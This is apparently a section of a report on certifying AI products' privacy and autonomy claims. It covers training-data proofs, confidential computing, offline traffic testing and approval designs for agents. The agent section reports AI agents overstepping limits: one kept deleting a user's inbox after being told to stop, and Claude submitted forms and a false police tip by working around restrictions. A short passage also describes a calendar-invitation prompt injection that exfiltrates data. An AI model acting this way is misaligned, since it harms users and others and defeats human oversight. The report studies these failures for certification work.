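Even a large set of training canaries can't detect a firm that uses chats only to evaluate finished models, which the label should also forbid. It also can't reveal training in a model that the certifier never gets to test, such as an internal abuse filter. Detecting a canary is very good grounds for withdrawing a label. If the certifier detects none, it must report the values of s and d that the test can rule out.

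### Proving what a training run consumed

Canaries sample a firm's behaviour. A more ambitious approach is to make the firm prove what data it used to train the model. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, named this problem "proof-of-training-data". It grew out of "proof-of-learning", a way for developers to show that they had trained a model they claimed to own. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) had already suggested using proof-of-learning to check that a developer trained only on an approved dataset.

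In Choi and colleagues' scheme, the developer gives the verifier a transcript containing the training data in order, the code, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier then runs three kinds of check.

One test relies on a model being unusually good at predicting the data it has just trained on. This effect fades as training continues, so each checkpoint should do best on the batch of data that the developer lists immediately before it. If the developer invented the checkpoint, this pattern is missing.

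Another method fixes the order of the training data. The developer has to compute this order, and the model's random starting point, from a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset. Changing a single character in the dataset gives a completely different order, so it is very hard to invent a false dataset afterwards that fits the finished model.

The last check is to repeat some of the training. The verifier picks two checkpoints, trains from the first on the data listed for that segment, and sees whether the result roughly matches the second.

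Choi and colleagues tested this mainly on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. When they sampled 1 percent of the data, the new checks took about 1.3 percent as much computing as the original training. Repeating segments of the training takes additional computing.

The method is weakest at detecting undisclosed training data, which is what a no-training label most needs it to detect. A cheating seller would list its other data accurately and leave out the user chats it had added. The memory check can't find those chats because the verifier doesn't know what text to look for. Repeating the training segment that contained them can reveal them, and large additions also show up as an unusual jump between checkpoints. In the GPT-2 experiment, which had 18 segments, a verifier who repeated two at random would have an 11 percent chance of picking the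 one with the hidden chats. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their checks would miss a modest amount of data added in a few segments.

The method also excludes reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for better answers, because the data isn't known in advance. Many companies use human ratings this way, so the method doesn't cover one of the most likely ways a user's chats could be used for training.

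Later researchers worked on two of the obstacles. The first is that different chips give slightly different results, which makes repeated training hard to compare. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) recorded how the first computer rounded its numbers and got exact matches across three types of graphics chip, again with a small GPT-2. The second is that the verifier in the 2023 scheme sees the developer's data and model. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) used a cryptographic proof that reveals neither. It took 15 minutes per training step for an image model with ten million parameters. At that speed, the 18,000 steps of the GPT-2 experiment would take about six months, and a commercial chatbot is many thousands of times larger.

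Even a fast, perfect proof for one model wouldn't show that the company had trained no others, so the certifier would need a complete list of models. The certifier would also have to recognise users' chats in the proven dataset, and a chat that the firm had rewritten as fictional dialogue would look like any other text. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* also warns that developers may refuse to reveal their transcripts for commercial reasons. For now, a scheme shouldn't print "proven" on the label, but it could reasonably ask sellers to keep tamper-evident logs of their training data for an auditor to check later.

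### Services that the operator cannot read

A company can't train on chats it never holds in readable form. Ordinary encryption protects a chat on its way to the company and in storage, but the server has to decrypt it before the model can answer. Confidential computing removes most of this exposure by processing the chat inside a protected part of a chip, which even the server's administrators aren't supposed to be able to read.

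The user's device needs some way to know that such a server is at the other end. Remote attestation, a cryptographic report from a computer showing which software it is running, provides it. In outline:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.

2. When the server starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.

3. The chip signs a report that contains the fingerprint and an encryption key for that server.

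4. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the fingerprint on a list of approved software.

5. If both are in order, the device encrypts the chat so that only that server can read it.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the best-known consumer service of this kind, announced in 2024. An iPhone sends the service requests that are too demanding for the phone, but only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple promises that the servers keep nothing after replying, that its staff have no privileged access, and that an attacker can't direct a particular person's requests to a compromised machine. It publishes the software so that outsiders can check these promises. SecurityWeek reported that Apple had also released source code for key components and was offering between $50,000 and $1 million for reports of serious flaws.

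The attestation proves that a genuine chip is running a particular program, but not that the program is harmless. If the approved software copied every chat to a training set, the attestation would still be valid. Somebody has to read the software to check for this, and buyers also have to trust the chip's maker and the app on their own device.

Outside reviews of Apple's system have been narrow. The SOC 3 audit covered the set-up of servers. *PCC* (2024), by the security firm Trail of Bits, called the design a "bold step forward, not without flaws", but was based only on Apple's announcement. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (2026) announced that some requests would run on Google's servers with Nvidia chips. Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of that hardware and, for the most sensitive parts, requires attestation based on at least two independent suppliers. But it also said that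 the full protections would arrive gradually over a summer preview, so a "cannot" label granted on the day of the announcement would have been premature.

Google's newer service, Private AI Compute, has had a more thorough review. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) spent 100 person-days on it for the security firm NCC Group, at Google's request, and reported the results in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. They found ways to overload parts of the system and a timing weakness that might reveal which user had sent a request, though they rated that weakness hard to exploit. The review did not cover the phone apps or the underlying AMD security platform.

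Anderson and colleagues' main conclusion is that a rogue administrator would find it very hard to get at a user's data, but the data is safe "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides" otherwise. In the version they reviewed, the phone doesn't check the attestation. It trusts a key that Google's systems release only after another Google system has checked the server. They consider this reliance on Google unavoidable, because whoever builds the chips could build in a way to extract the data. Computing on encrypted data would solve the problem in theory but is far too slow for a modern AI model. Google says it will let outside experts inspect the attestations in future.

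Buyers mostly worry about what the company will do with their chats, and this design does not rule out a company-wide decision to train on them. The service could fairly carry the label "Google staff cannot read your chats", but not "Google cannot train on your chats".

Reviewers have also found serious mistakes in how companies build such systems. Before launching the service that lets AI process encrypted WhatsApp messages, Meta hired Trail of Bits to examine it. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them of high severity. One was that the system accepted old attestation reports, so a server that had changed since its report was made could in principle still pass the check. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) says that several of the flaws had broken the privacy model and that Meta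 had fixed them all. It concludes that any input the fingerprint doesn't cover can give attackers a way in.

Smaller providers have had more serious problems after launch. In *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, Miller (2026) describes one provider whose breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and another whose approved software had a flaw that let attackers run their own code inside the protected area. Volunteers do much of the checking of these smaller providers, and Miller admits that four volunteer reviews, including his own, missed a flaw in a third service. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), writing for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, conclude in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* that protected hardware hasn't settled the conflict between AI and encrypted messaging.

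Despite these failures, this is the only approach that can justify the word "cannot", and then only for a named version whose software outsiders have examined. Few chatbot subscribers can buy it yet. The Canadian company Cohere sells a confidential service to businesses and, according to Kerner, plans to publish the software that runs it so that auditors can confirm it doesn't log or export data. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI began a pilot in November 2026 with a small group of business customers. Apple and Google offer the protection to phone owners, but only for certain features. For instance, when an iPhone passes a question to ChatGPT, the request doesn't go through Private Cloud Compute, so a label on the phone would have to name the features it covers.

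## Checking that a product works fully offline

"Fully offline" is the easiest of the three claims to check, because a violation happens in the buyer's home rather than in the company's data centre, where training on chats would take place. The data has to leave the device by radio or cable, and a laboratory can record it on the way out. Any transmission breaks the claim, whatever it contains, so the tester doesn't need to decrypt it.

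Buyers can do part of the test themselves with airplane mode, and some home routers show how much data each device has sent. But a router doesn't record what a device sends over Bluetooth or the mobile network, and few buyers would keep checking for a month.

### A test protocol

These steps assume the strict wording suggested earlier, under which the product sends no data by any route after installation.

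1. List every radio and port. Open the device, identify each part that could transmit, and compare the result with the seller's parts list. For an app, list its permissions and any code from other companies.

2. Cut the network and run every function, including the ones people rarely use.

3. Restore the network and record all traffic during setup, use, idle time and a factory reset.

4. Install the next update and repeat the earlier steps.

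5. Inspect the companion app and any account the product needs, and record the phone's traffic as well as the device's.

Google's Nest Secure shows why the test should start with the hardware. Google began selling this home alarm in autumn 2017, but in January 2019 the published specifications still didn't mention its microphone, SecurityWeek reported. Customers learned of the microphone the next month, when Google announced that the alarm could now run its voice assistant. Google said the microphone "was never intended to be a secret" and called the omission an error, according to Fortune (2019). Nextgov's *The Microphones That May Be Hidden in Your Home* (2019) quotes the company's explanation that it had included the microphone for possible future features and had not used it.

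If that is right, a laboratory could have recorded the alarm's traffic throughout 2018 without finding any audio. A technician who opened the case would probably have found the microphone on the first day. An unused Wi-Fi chip in an "offline" product would raise the same problem, because the seller could start using it after the laboratory had finished testing.

Many connected products fail when testers cut the network. In *Network Service Dependencies in Commodity Internet-of-Things Devices* (2019), only a smart plug and a smoke alarm kept working normally. Two smart speakers still recognised their wake words but could only tell the user to check the connection. *Is Your Kettle Smarter Than a Hacker?* (2024) found that 21 of 41 home devices had no local connection to keep them working if the seller's servers failed. Passing this step shows only that a product can work offline, so the recording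 in step 3 matters more.

### What a short recording misses

To catch delayed uploads, the tester should first check whether the product stores the data it collects during an outage, and for how long, as *A Testing Tool for IoT Systems Operating with Limited Network Connectivity* (2021) recommends. The tester should then use the product heavily with the network off, and start recording traffic before turning the network back on.

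The recording also has to be long enough. Suppose a device uploads data once every 30 days. A seven-day recording that starts on a random day has a 7 in 30 chance (about 23 percent) of catching the upload, so the test will pass more than three-quarters of such devices. A 30-day recording is certain to catch it. If the device instead has a 1 in 30 chance of uploading each day, no recording is certain to catch an upload, and the laboratory needs to record for 89 days to have a 95 percent chance. Testing several units in the same week doesn't help if they all upload on the same date. Moving the device's clock forward might trigger the upload sooner, unless the device gets the time from a server.

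Academic recordings tend to be far shorter than that. Jin, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Security and Privacy Measurement on Chinese Consumer IoT Traffic*, recorded 77 home devices during setup, use, idle time and deletion, because they had found that traffic differed between these phases. They also recorded ten devices again after a firmware update. The recordings totalled 108 hours, or about 1.4 hours per device. A recording of that length has about a 0.2 percent chance of catching a brief monthly upload. The study wasn't looking for rare uploads, but a certifier who is looking for them should record for longer.

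Some transmissions happen only after a particular event, such as a crash that triggers a crash report, so the tester has to cause the event. An app that checks its licence once a month may work in airplane mode for weeks and then stop. An AI app may also download a model long after installation, and the request for the download sends data out. SC Media's *Google Chrome silently downloads large AI model, raising privacy concerns* describes how the researcher Alexander Hanff found Chrome downloading a 4 GB model, Gemini Nano, in the background in April 2026.

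The most routine failure is telemetry, automatic reports on how a product is running. Some of this traffic is unrelated to what the user asked for. *Blocking without Breaking* (2021) describes a way to identify such traffic by blocking a device's connections and checking whether its main function still works. The survey *Analyzing Consumer IoT Traffic from Security and Privacy Perspectives* (2024) reports a measurement in which 52 percent of devices contacted destinations they didn't need.

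The tester should also try to connect to the product from outside. Some programs that run AI models on a home computer can answer requests from other machines, and a careless setting can open them to the whole internet. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, 2026) found 32,723 publicly reachable copies of one such program, Ollama, in July 2026. A recording of traffic on a laboratory network might show nothing from such a program because nobody there had sent it a request.

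A device with only a Bluetooth radio can pass all of these tests while its phone app uploads everything the device collects. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (2026) examined more than 61,000 abandoned companion apps and found that about 99 percent used none of the phone's own sensors, and that the apps relied mainly on the network and cloud services. If a product needs such an app, the label has to cover both the device and the app, because "works offline" printed on the device alone would mislead buyers.

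### Which barriers are strongest

No recording can rule out a later upload, so a certifier should also look for a technical barrier to uploads. The table ranks four such barriers from strongest to weakest, mainly by how hard each is to undo.

| Barrier | Who could undo it | How a laboratory can check it |
|---|---|---|
| No radio fitted | Someone with tools and a spare part | Open the case and inspect the circuit board |
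| Physical switch | Anyone holding the device | Trace the circuit, then scan for radio signals with the switch off |
| Operating-system network permission | The developer or the operating system's maker, through an update | Read the permissions of that version and try to get data out |
| Software setting | The seller, through an update | Read the code, if the seller allows it, and record traffic |

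Even a device with no radio may have a USB port, and a connected computer could collect the device's data through it. A physical switch for the radio is worth including only if it breaks the circuit. A switch that only signals the software to turn the radio off is no more reliable than a software setting.

Operating-system permissions are probably the most useful barrier for AI apps, since most people will run them on a phone with several radios. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) explains, for example, that since Android 12, features in a protected part of the system have had no permission to open internet connections. Google made this change so that outsiders could verify its claims about what those features send. Anything they send goes through separate services, whose code Google publishes. Google's *Gemini Nano* describes the same arrangement, which covers even model downloads,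 for AICore, the Android component that runs the company's on-device model.

An app without network permission could still pass data to another app that has it. The certifier therefore needs to check which other programs the app can exchange data with. AICore can communicate with only a few system packages, and Google can change that list only in a full update of the operating system.

Software settings come last because the seller controls both the setting and the code behind it. Amazon, for example, withdrew local voice processing from its Echo speakers. Sellers can also change how they describe a setting. In Chrome 147, the description of the on-device AI setting promised that models could run "without sending your data to Google servers". heise online's *Chrome* confirmed in May 2026 that version 148 had dropped those words, and called the purpose of the change unclear. The blog That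 Privacy Guy suggested that the old promise was false, that Google was about to change how the feature worked, or that its lawyers no longer wanted to defend the wording. The deletion alone can't show which explanation is right, or that Chrome sent anyone's data to Google. But a certifier that had relied on the promise in version 147 would have had to reassess the product for version 148.

### What on-device AI products still send

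Many products sold as "on-device" AI use the cloud for some features. According to an Apple page updated in September 2026, a model on the iPhone identifies the most important notifications, but a request to generate an image goes to Apple's Private Cloud Compute. Apple may record the approximate size of such a request, the features it used and how long it took, but not its content. Users can export a report of requests to Private Cloud Compute and to extensions such as ChatGPT. The report helps a curious buyer, but Siri also uses other Apple servers.

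In *AppleStorm*, Magid (2025) recorded Siri's network traffic on a Mac for Lumia, which sells AI traffic monitoring. "Hello" and a question about the time produced no traffic, so a tester who stopped there might have concluded that Siri worked locally. When asked about the weather, Siri sent Apple the Mac's location and a list of its weather apps. When Magid sent a WhatsApp message through Siri, the text and the recipient's phone number went to Siri's servers. Siri could still send the message when Magid blocked the connection to Apple, so the upload wasn't needed to send it.

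Apple told Magid in March 2025 that it would work towards a fix, but in July it attributed the problem to the way other companies' apps use Siri. Magid saw the same behaviour with Apple's own iMessage, which makes that explanation less convincing. Apple may have changed Siri since then, so the results are more useful as an example of how to test an assistant than as evidence of what Siri sends today.

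Google's ML Kit lets developers add on-device AI to Android apps. Google lists the telemetry that the kit collects in all its features: details of the phone and the app, response times, the size of inputs and outputs, error codes, and events such as model downloads. The generative features also report which languages the user has configured. The list doesn't include the user's text, so an app built this way might truthfully claim that "your text stays on your phone", but it couldn't claim to be fully offline.

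Programs that run downloadable models come closer to working fully offline. LM Studio's *Offline Operation* says that nothing users type into a chat with a local model leaves their device, and that they can chat without a connection once they have downloaded a model. A guide from New York University's School of Professional Studies says the program still collects some basic information when users search for, download or update models. LM Studio could qualify for a strict label only if something blocked those connections after setup.

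Google's AI Edge Gallery also runs downloaded models. Pandey (2026) reported that it was coming to Macs, where it would run the company's Gemma models entirely offline (*Google's new Mac app keeps your AI chats off the internet*). The phone version's store description reads "fully offline, private, and lightning-fast", but an automated scan by AppGoblin in April 2026 detected two analytics tools and code from one advertising network in the app (*Google AI Edge Gallery*). This is weak evidence against the offline claim, because an app can contain such code without using it, but it gives a laboratory good reason to record the app's traffic before granting a label.

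Makers' documents are often not enough to establish whether a product works fully offline. In *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, Chung and Badhe (2026) examined the public documents for four systems, including Apple's and Google's on-device models and Microsoft Recall, which keeps searchable screenshots of what a user does on a PC. For all four, the documents left it unclear whether users would get proper notice when a feature used an outside tool or sent data elsewhere. For example, Microsoft states that Recall stores and analyses its screenshots without the cloud, but Recall's diagnostics and its requests for information about web pages take separate routes. Chung and Badhe, who both work for Google, ran no traffic tests. They warn that a traffic recording that shows no data leaving the device can give false assurance unless the tester has first worked out which routes it covered.

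### What "offline" does not promise

An offline model isn't necessarily accurate. Models that fit on a phone are much smaller than those in a data centre and tend to know less. In July 2025 the software developer Willison quoted a writer whose old iPhone could run a small Llama model that "hallucinates constantly", or keeps making things up. Newer small models are better, but an offline assistant still can't look up a recent drug warning.

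A product that stays offline can still be unsafe. Its model can give dangerous advice, and the developer has no way to notice the problem or correct it quickly. The product also misses security fixes unless its owner installs them by hand.

Other people who use the same computer may be able to read chats with an offline model, though buyers are perhaps most likely to assume that "offline" means private. Ibrahim and colleagues planted random codes in prompts to models running on their own machines. They recovered the codes from the computer's memory after the model had replied, and found that some apps also saved prompts unencrypted on the disk. An ordinary program running under the same user account could access them. In llama.cpp, a program that several people can share, one user could open another's saved conversation in all 200 attempts. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) found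 that Ollama keeps its logs in the user's home folder by default, where an investigator would know to look.

An offline label should carry a short warning, such as "Other people who use this device may be able to read your chats." That risk may not matter much to someone hiding a medical question from an advertiser, but if they are hiding it from a violent partner who knows the computer's password, the risk matters far more than whether the app connects to the internet.

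## Checking that a product takes no autonomous actions

A product that passes the offline test can't email anyone or book a flight, though it could still delete files on the device. Most people want an assistant that can access their inbox, calendar and shops. For such an assistant, a certifier has to work out what it could change and what would stop it.

### What counts as an action

An AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks is usually called an agent. Researchers have no agreed way to measure how autonomous an agent is. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) pointed out this gap. Seventeen months later, *Defining AI Agents* (2026) still listed three measures, based on how well the agent performs its tasks, what role it plays, or what role the user plays. A label can avoid this problem by listing the changes the product could make in the world: sending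 a message, buying something, deleting or editing a file, posting in public, or running code.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) used similar categories for people with no software background: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Accessing information changes nothing, so an assistant could read every message in an inbox and still keep a label saying it takes no autonomous actions. Buyers may not expect that, so the label should also state what the assistant can read.

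Running code is hard to classify because its effects depend on what the code can access. A program that adds up expenses in an environment with no access to the network or the user's files changes nothing outside the conversation. With access to both, the tool that runs it could do almost anything the user's account can do, so a certifier should treat that tool as capable of every other action on the list.

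### Four borderline cases

Opening a web link can send out the user's information, so the definition suggested earlier covers it even though it looks like reading. A reasonable rule would let the assistant open an address that the user typed or clicked, but require it to ask before opening one that it found or put together itself.

Saving a memory affects later conversations, so strictly speaking it is a change outside the current one. But it affects nobody else, and the user can undo it if the product lists what it has saved. A scheme could exempt memories if the product provides this list. However, a saved note such as "always accept Ana's invitations" must not count as approval for anything.

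When a user approves a scheduled task on Monday, they don't know exactly what the assistant will do on Friday. A task that only reads the calendar and writes a summary in the chat needs no approval, but one that reorders groceries does, so it would fall under the capped exception suggested earlier for repeating tasks.

Approvals that cover many occasions are probably the hardest case commercially. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that the coding agents Copilot CLI and Codex let users approve a single action or give broader permission for a session or longer. Such choices reduce the number of prompts but "silently widen the trusted surface", according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In an experiment by Yan, 35 people wrote 140 standing rules for an assistant. Only 10 were "allow" rules, yet in a single simulated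 day they let through 15 actions that nobody had asked for. If each approval is supposed to cover one change, a labelled product can't have an "always allow" button.

### Relying on instructions

The easiest way to support the claim is to instruct the model to ask before it acts. The model can still use its tools without asking, so the user's only protection is its tendency to follow the instruction. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

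Large developers have similar problems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude took actions it should not have, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in one incident Claude submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping first. Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given.

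This is good evidence that AI models sometimes take actions they were told not to take, since a company has little reason to invent such failures in its own product. It is weaker evidence about the assistants that consumers buy, because the cases come from evaluations and internal use, and Anthropic judged their real-world impact to be minimal. A set of examples also can't show how often such failures happen.

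Not every case clearly involved a broken instruction. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website, but its task was to make up and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip went to spam, and the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them more than eleven weeks later. People affected by an unwanted action may be no better able to notice it than the user is.

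Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The company evidently didn't want to rely on better training alone, and a certifier shouldn't either. Test sessions without a failure can only put an upper limit on the failure rate, so a product restrained only by instructions can be labelled "rarely acts without asking", with that limit stated, but never "cannot act without asking".

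### What an approval button is worth

A stronger design enforces the approval step in separate code that an inspector can check. If that code covers every route the assistant can use to act, the seller can truthfully say that the assistant cannot act until somebody presses Approve. But a route is easy to miss. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* had refused several permission requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the boundary.

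Even when the code covers everything, the protection depends on how people use the button. Yan tested this with 113 US residents who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 had to allow or deny every action. Another group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of Yan's four categories, and saw prompts only for categories they had set to "ask". The table shows how often people in these two groups approved the unrequested actions when prompted.

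| Unrequested action | Prompt for every action | Prompts under the user's own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 48% |
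| All seven | 40% | 67% |

People who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 unrequested ones (40 percent), or nearly three each. They approved 94 percent of the actions that the tasks required, so they weren't pressing Approve blindly. Some may have welcomed the extra help. Most seem to have found the call to the airport useful, and without it their approval rate for unrequested actions falls to 32 percent.

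For the remaining 44 participants, a model first screened the actions. It passed all seven unrequested actions to the user for a decision, and users approved 46 percent of them.

Rules that users wrote in advance gave less protection than asking every time. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions they were asked about. Selection could explain part of the gap, since people who chose "never" weren't asked about actions they would probably have refused, and Yan recruited some of this group later than the others. But even counting automatic refusals and approvals, 148 of the group's 245 unrequested actions (60 percent) went ahead. The experiment can't show why. Perhaps people who had already written rules felt they had been careful enough.

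Participants reported high control under all three designs, with no reliable difference between them. A scheme owner who relied on those ratings would have missed that one design let through 50% more unrequested actions than another.

The experiment measured how often people approve, but doesn't prove that they do so out of habit. It lasted about 11 minutes and involved no real money. People who see such prompts all day may well be less careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep the task moving rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Eighty of these involved automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make clear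 what the command would do to the files.

Clearer prompts should help, but probably not enough. Yan's prompts already described each action in plain language, including the amount, the recipient or the data involved.

If a user approves 40 percent of unwanted actions, the approval button still stops the other 60 percent, which makes it well worth having. But the label "nothing happens without your approval" would be true even of the unwanted actions that went ahead. "Asks before every change" describes the product more fairly.

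### Removing the tools from a calendar assistant

The word "cannot" on an assistant's label is accurate if the assistant has no means of acting. To change something in an outside service, an assistant needs a tool (code that sends the request) and a credential (a digital key that determines which requests the service will accept). If the key permits only reading, a calendar service will reject any request to add or delete an entry, regardless of what the model writes or the user approves.

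Suppose a seller submits a calendar assistant with ten tools. The certifier lists them and marks the ones that change something.

| Tool | What it changes | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Read events | Nothing | Keep |
| Find free times | Nothing | Keep |
| Create an event | Adds an entry and may email the guests | Remove |
| Move an event | Edits an entry and may email the guests | Remove |
| Delete an event | Erases an entry | Remove |
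| Reply to an invitation | Sends a message to the organiser | Remove |
| Look up travel times | Sends addresses to a map company | Remove |
| Open links found in events | Sends a request to an outside computer | Remove |
| Save a preference | Affects later conversations | Keep, with a list the user can edit |
| Write a morning summary in the chat | Nothing outside the chat | Keep |

The seller deletes the code for the six tools marked "Remove" and swaps the assistant's key for a read-only one. Deleting the code alone would leave a key that a later update could use to edit the calendar.

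To check the result, the certifier takes the assistant's own key and tries to add, edit and delete an entry directly, without going through the model. The service should refuse each time. This might take an afternoon, far less than the thousands of test sessions behind a numerical limit. The read-only key has no effect on web links or travel times, because those requests go to other companies. For those, the certifier has to confirm that the assistant can connect only to the calendar service and the seller's own servers. The label could then read:

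> Version 4.1 of this assistant can read your calendar. It cannot add, change or delete entries, reply to invitations, email your guests or open links. Your calendar service enforces the read-only access. The assistant saves preferences, which you can see and delete.

The claim holds until the seller asks for a key with broader permissions and the user grants it. Until then, the assistant can suggest a time for a meeting, but the user has to enter it. Many buyers would find that tedious, and sellers will probably prefer to offer an approval button and accept a weaker label. Still, some users accept such limits. GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers a read-only mode for agents. About 17 percent of users turn it on, according to a blog post by the Model Context Protocol (2026), a project that maintains a standard for connecting AI apps to outside tools.

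### The read-only hint

Under that standard, a toolmaker can mark a tool with a "read-only" hint, meaning the tool doesn't modify its environment. An app may then skip the confirmation prompt. The hint is a self-declaration, because the standard requires no outside check.

Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* warns that apps should never base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers, the programs that provide the tools. The project's blog post points out that a server can claim to be read-only and still delete the user's files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how an app could use a flag that it couldn't trust. As a compromise, the project kept the hints, required apps to distrust them by default, and let each app decide how much weight to give them. In practice, most apps trust whatever the user has installed.

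An accurate hint can also mislead. A tool that opens web pages may modify nothing and so be correctly marked read-only, even though it sends requests to other people's computers. The protocol has a separate "open-world" hint for tools that interact with outside systems.

A tool's risk also depends on the other tools in the session. Anyone can put text into a user's calendar by sending an invitation, and models can't reliably tell that text from the user's own instructions. If the assistant can also read private data and contact the outside world, a hostile invitation could lead it to send that data out. Model Context Protocol reports that researchers have demonstrated this with a calendar tool and a tool for running code. The calendar assistant should therefore not have a tool for opening links, even though opening a link edits nothing in the calendar.

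A certifier could have a model read each tool's description instead of trusting the hint, but that isn't reliable enough either. Yan built such a classifier and simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The classifier missed 14 percent of the tools that the rules should have blocked, even though Yan hadn't included deliberately misleading descriptions. The certifier will have to run each tool and see what changes.

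### Autonomy certificates

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed something closer to a certified label. An outside body would issue an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that sets the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate, given its model, its tools and its environment. The five levels depend on the user's role:

1. As operator, the user directs the work, and the agent acts only on request.
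2. As collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
3. As consultant, the user gives advice and preferences while the agent leads.
4. As approver, the user steps in only when the agent gets stuck or needs permission for a consequential action.
5. As observer, the user can watch the agent or switch it off, and nothing else.

The developer would give the certifier a working agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent operates at the claimed level of autonomy and no higher. The certifier would run private tests before granting the certificate. If the agent's tools or environment changed, the developer would have to renew the certificate, perhaps through a faster process for minor updates. A label scheme could adopt this renewal rule almost unchanged, because one new tool can turn a read-only calendar assistant into one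 that sends email.

The levels are less suitable for a consumer label. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how far an agent is designed to work without its user, and treat its tools separately. Their example is an agent that has only a calculator and runs unsupervised in the background. It is highly autonomous, although it can hardly do any harm. An assistant that holds the user's bank login and asks before each payment would get a lower level, which shoppers would probably take to mean that it was safer. Feng and colleagues intended the certificates for developers, auditors and other agents, who would at least have the technical details.

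The proposed test has a similar problem. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and the tester then adds help until the agent reaches a chosen success rate. The less help it needs, the higher its autonomy level. Suppose an agent books the wrong hotel without asking. Because it failed the task, the tester gives it more help, and it may end up with a low autonomy level even though it spent the user's money without permission. To support a "no autonomous actions" label, the tester would have to count every unapproved action, including those in failed attempts.

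## How often to test: what checks of food, energy and app labels found

Every check described so far costs money, so a scheme owner will be tempted to run it only once, before granting the label, or to accept the seller's paperwork instead. Several familiar labels have worked like this for years. Outsiders have tested some of the products that carry them, and the results give a rough idea of how many false claims build up without regular independent testing.

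### Meat raised without antibiotics

A "raised without antibiotics" label covers an animal's whole life, so a shopper can't check it, just as a chatbot user can't check a claim about training. US meat companies charge extra for such meat. To get the label approved, a producer gives the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) a description of its controls, a plan for separating animals that needed treatment, and a signed affidavit. According to CIDRAP News' *Testing finds antibiotics in 'Raised Without Antibiotics' cattle*, the department didn't run tests to verify the claim. It tested about 7,000 animals a year, but only for residues large enough to harm someone who ate the meat.

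*Policy reforms for antibiotic use claims in livestock* (Price, Rogers and Lo, 2022) reported urine tests of 699 cattle from a "No Antibiotics Ever" programme, carried out over seven months at one slaughter plant. The cattle came in 312 lots from 33 feedyards, where cattle are fattened before slaughter. Forty-two percent of the feedyards had at least one animal that tested positive for antibiotics. Lots with a positive animal made up about 15 percent of the cattle processed. The company that makes the rapid test took part in the study, which is a reason for some caution, but an outside laboratory confirmed residues in 24 of the 26 positive samples it checked.

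The 15 percent figure is the share of cattle that arrived in a lot where at least one tested animal was positive. Government publications have misreported it, one as the share of feedlots with a positive animal and another as the share of cattle with residues. The average lot had 122 animals, and the researchers tested about two of them, so the figure can be higher or lower than the share of cattle that were treated. If a feedyard had treated a tenth of a lot, two tests would detect a treated animal only 19 percent of the time. When they did, all 122 animals would count towards the 15 percent, although about 110 of them were untreated.

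Testing two animals per lot works much better for judging a feedyard than for judging a single lot. The average feedyard in the study sent nine or ten lots, so about 21 of its animals were tested. If it had treated a tenth of its cattle, spread evenly over the lots, 21 tests would have an 89 percent chance of finding at least one treated animal. A certifier of AI products could likewise run a small test on each release, since ten such tests together are fairly good evidence about the seller even though each is weak evidence about the version tested.

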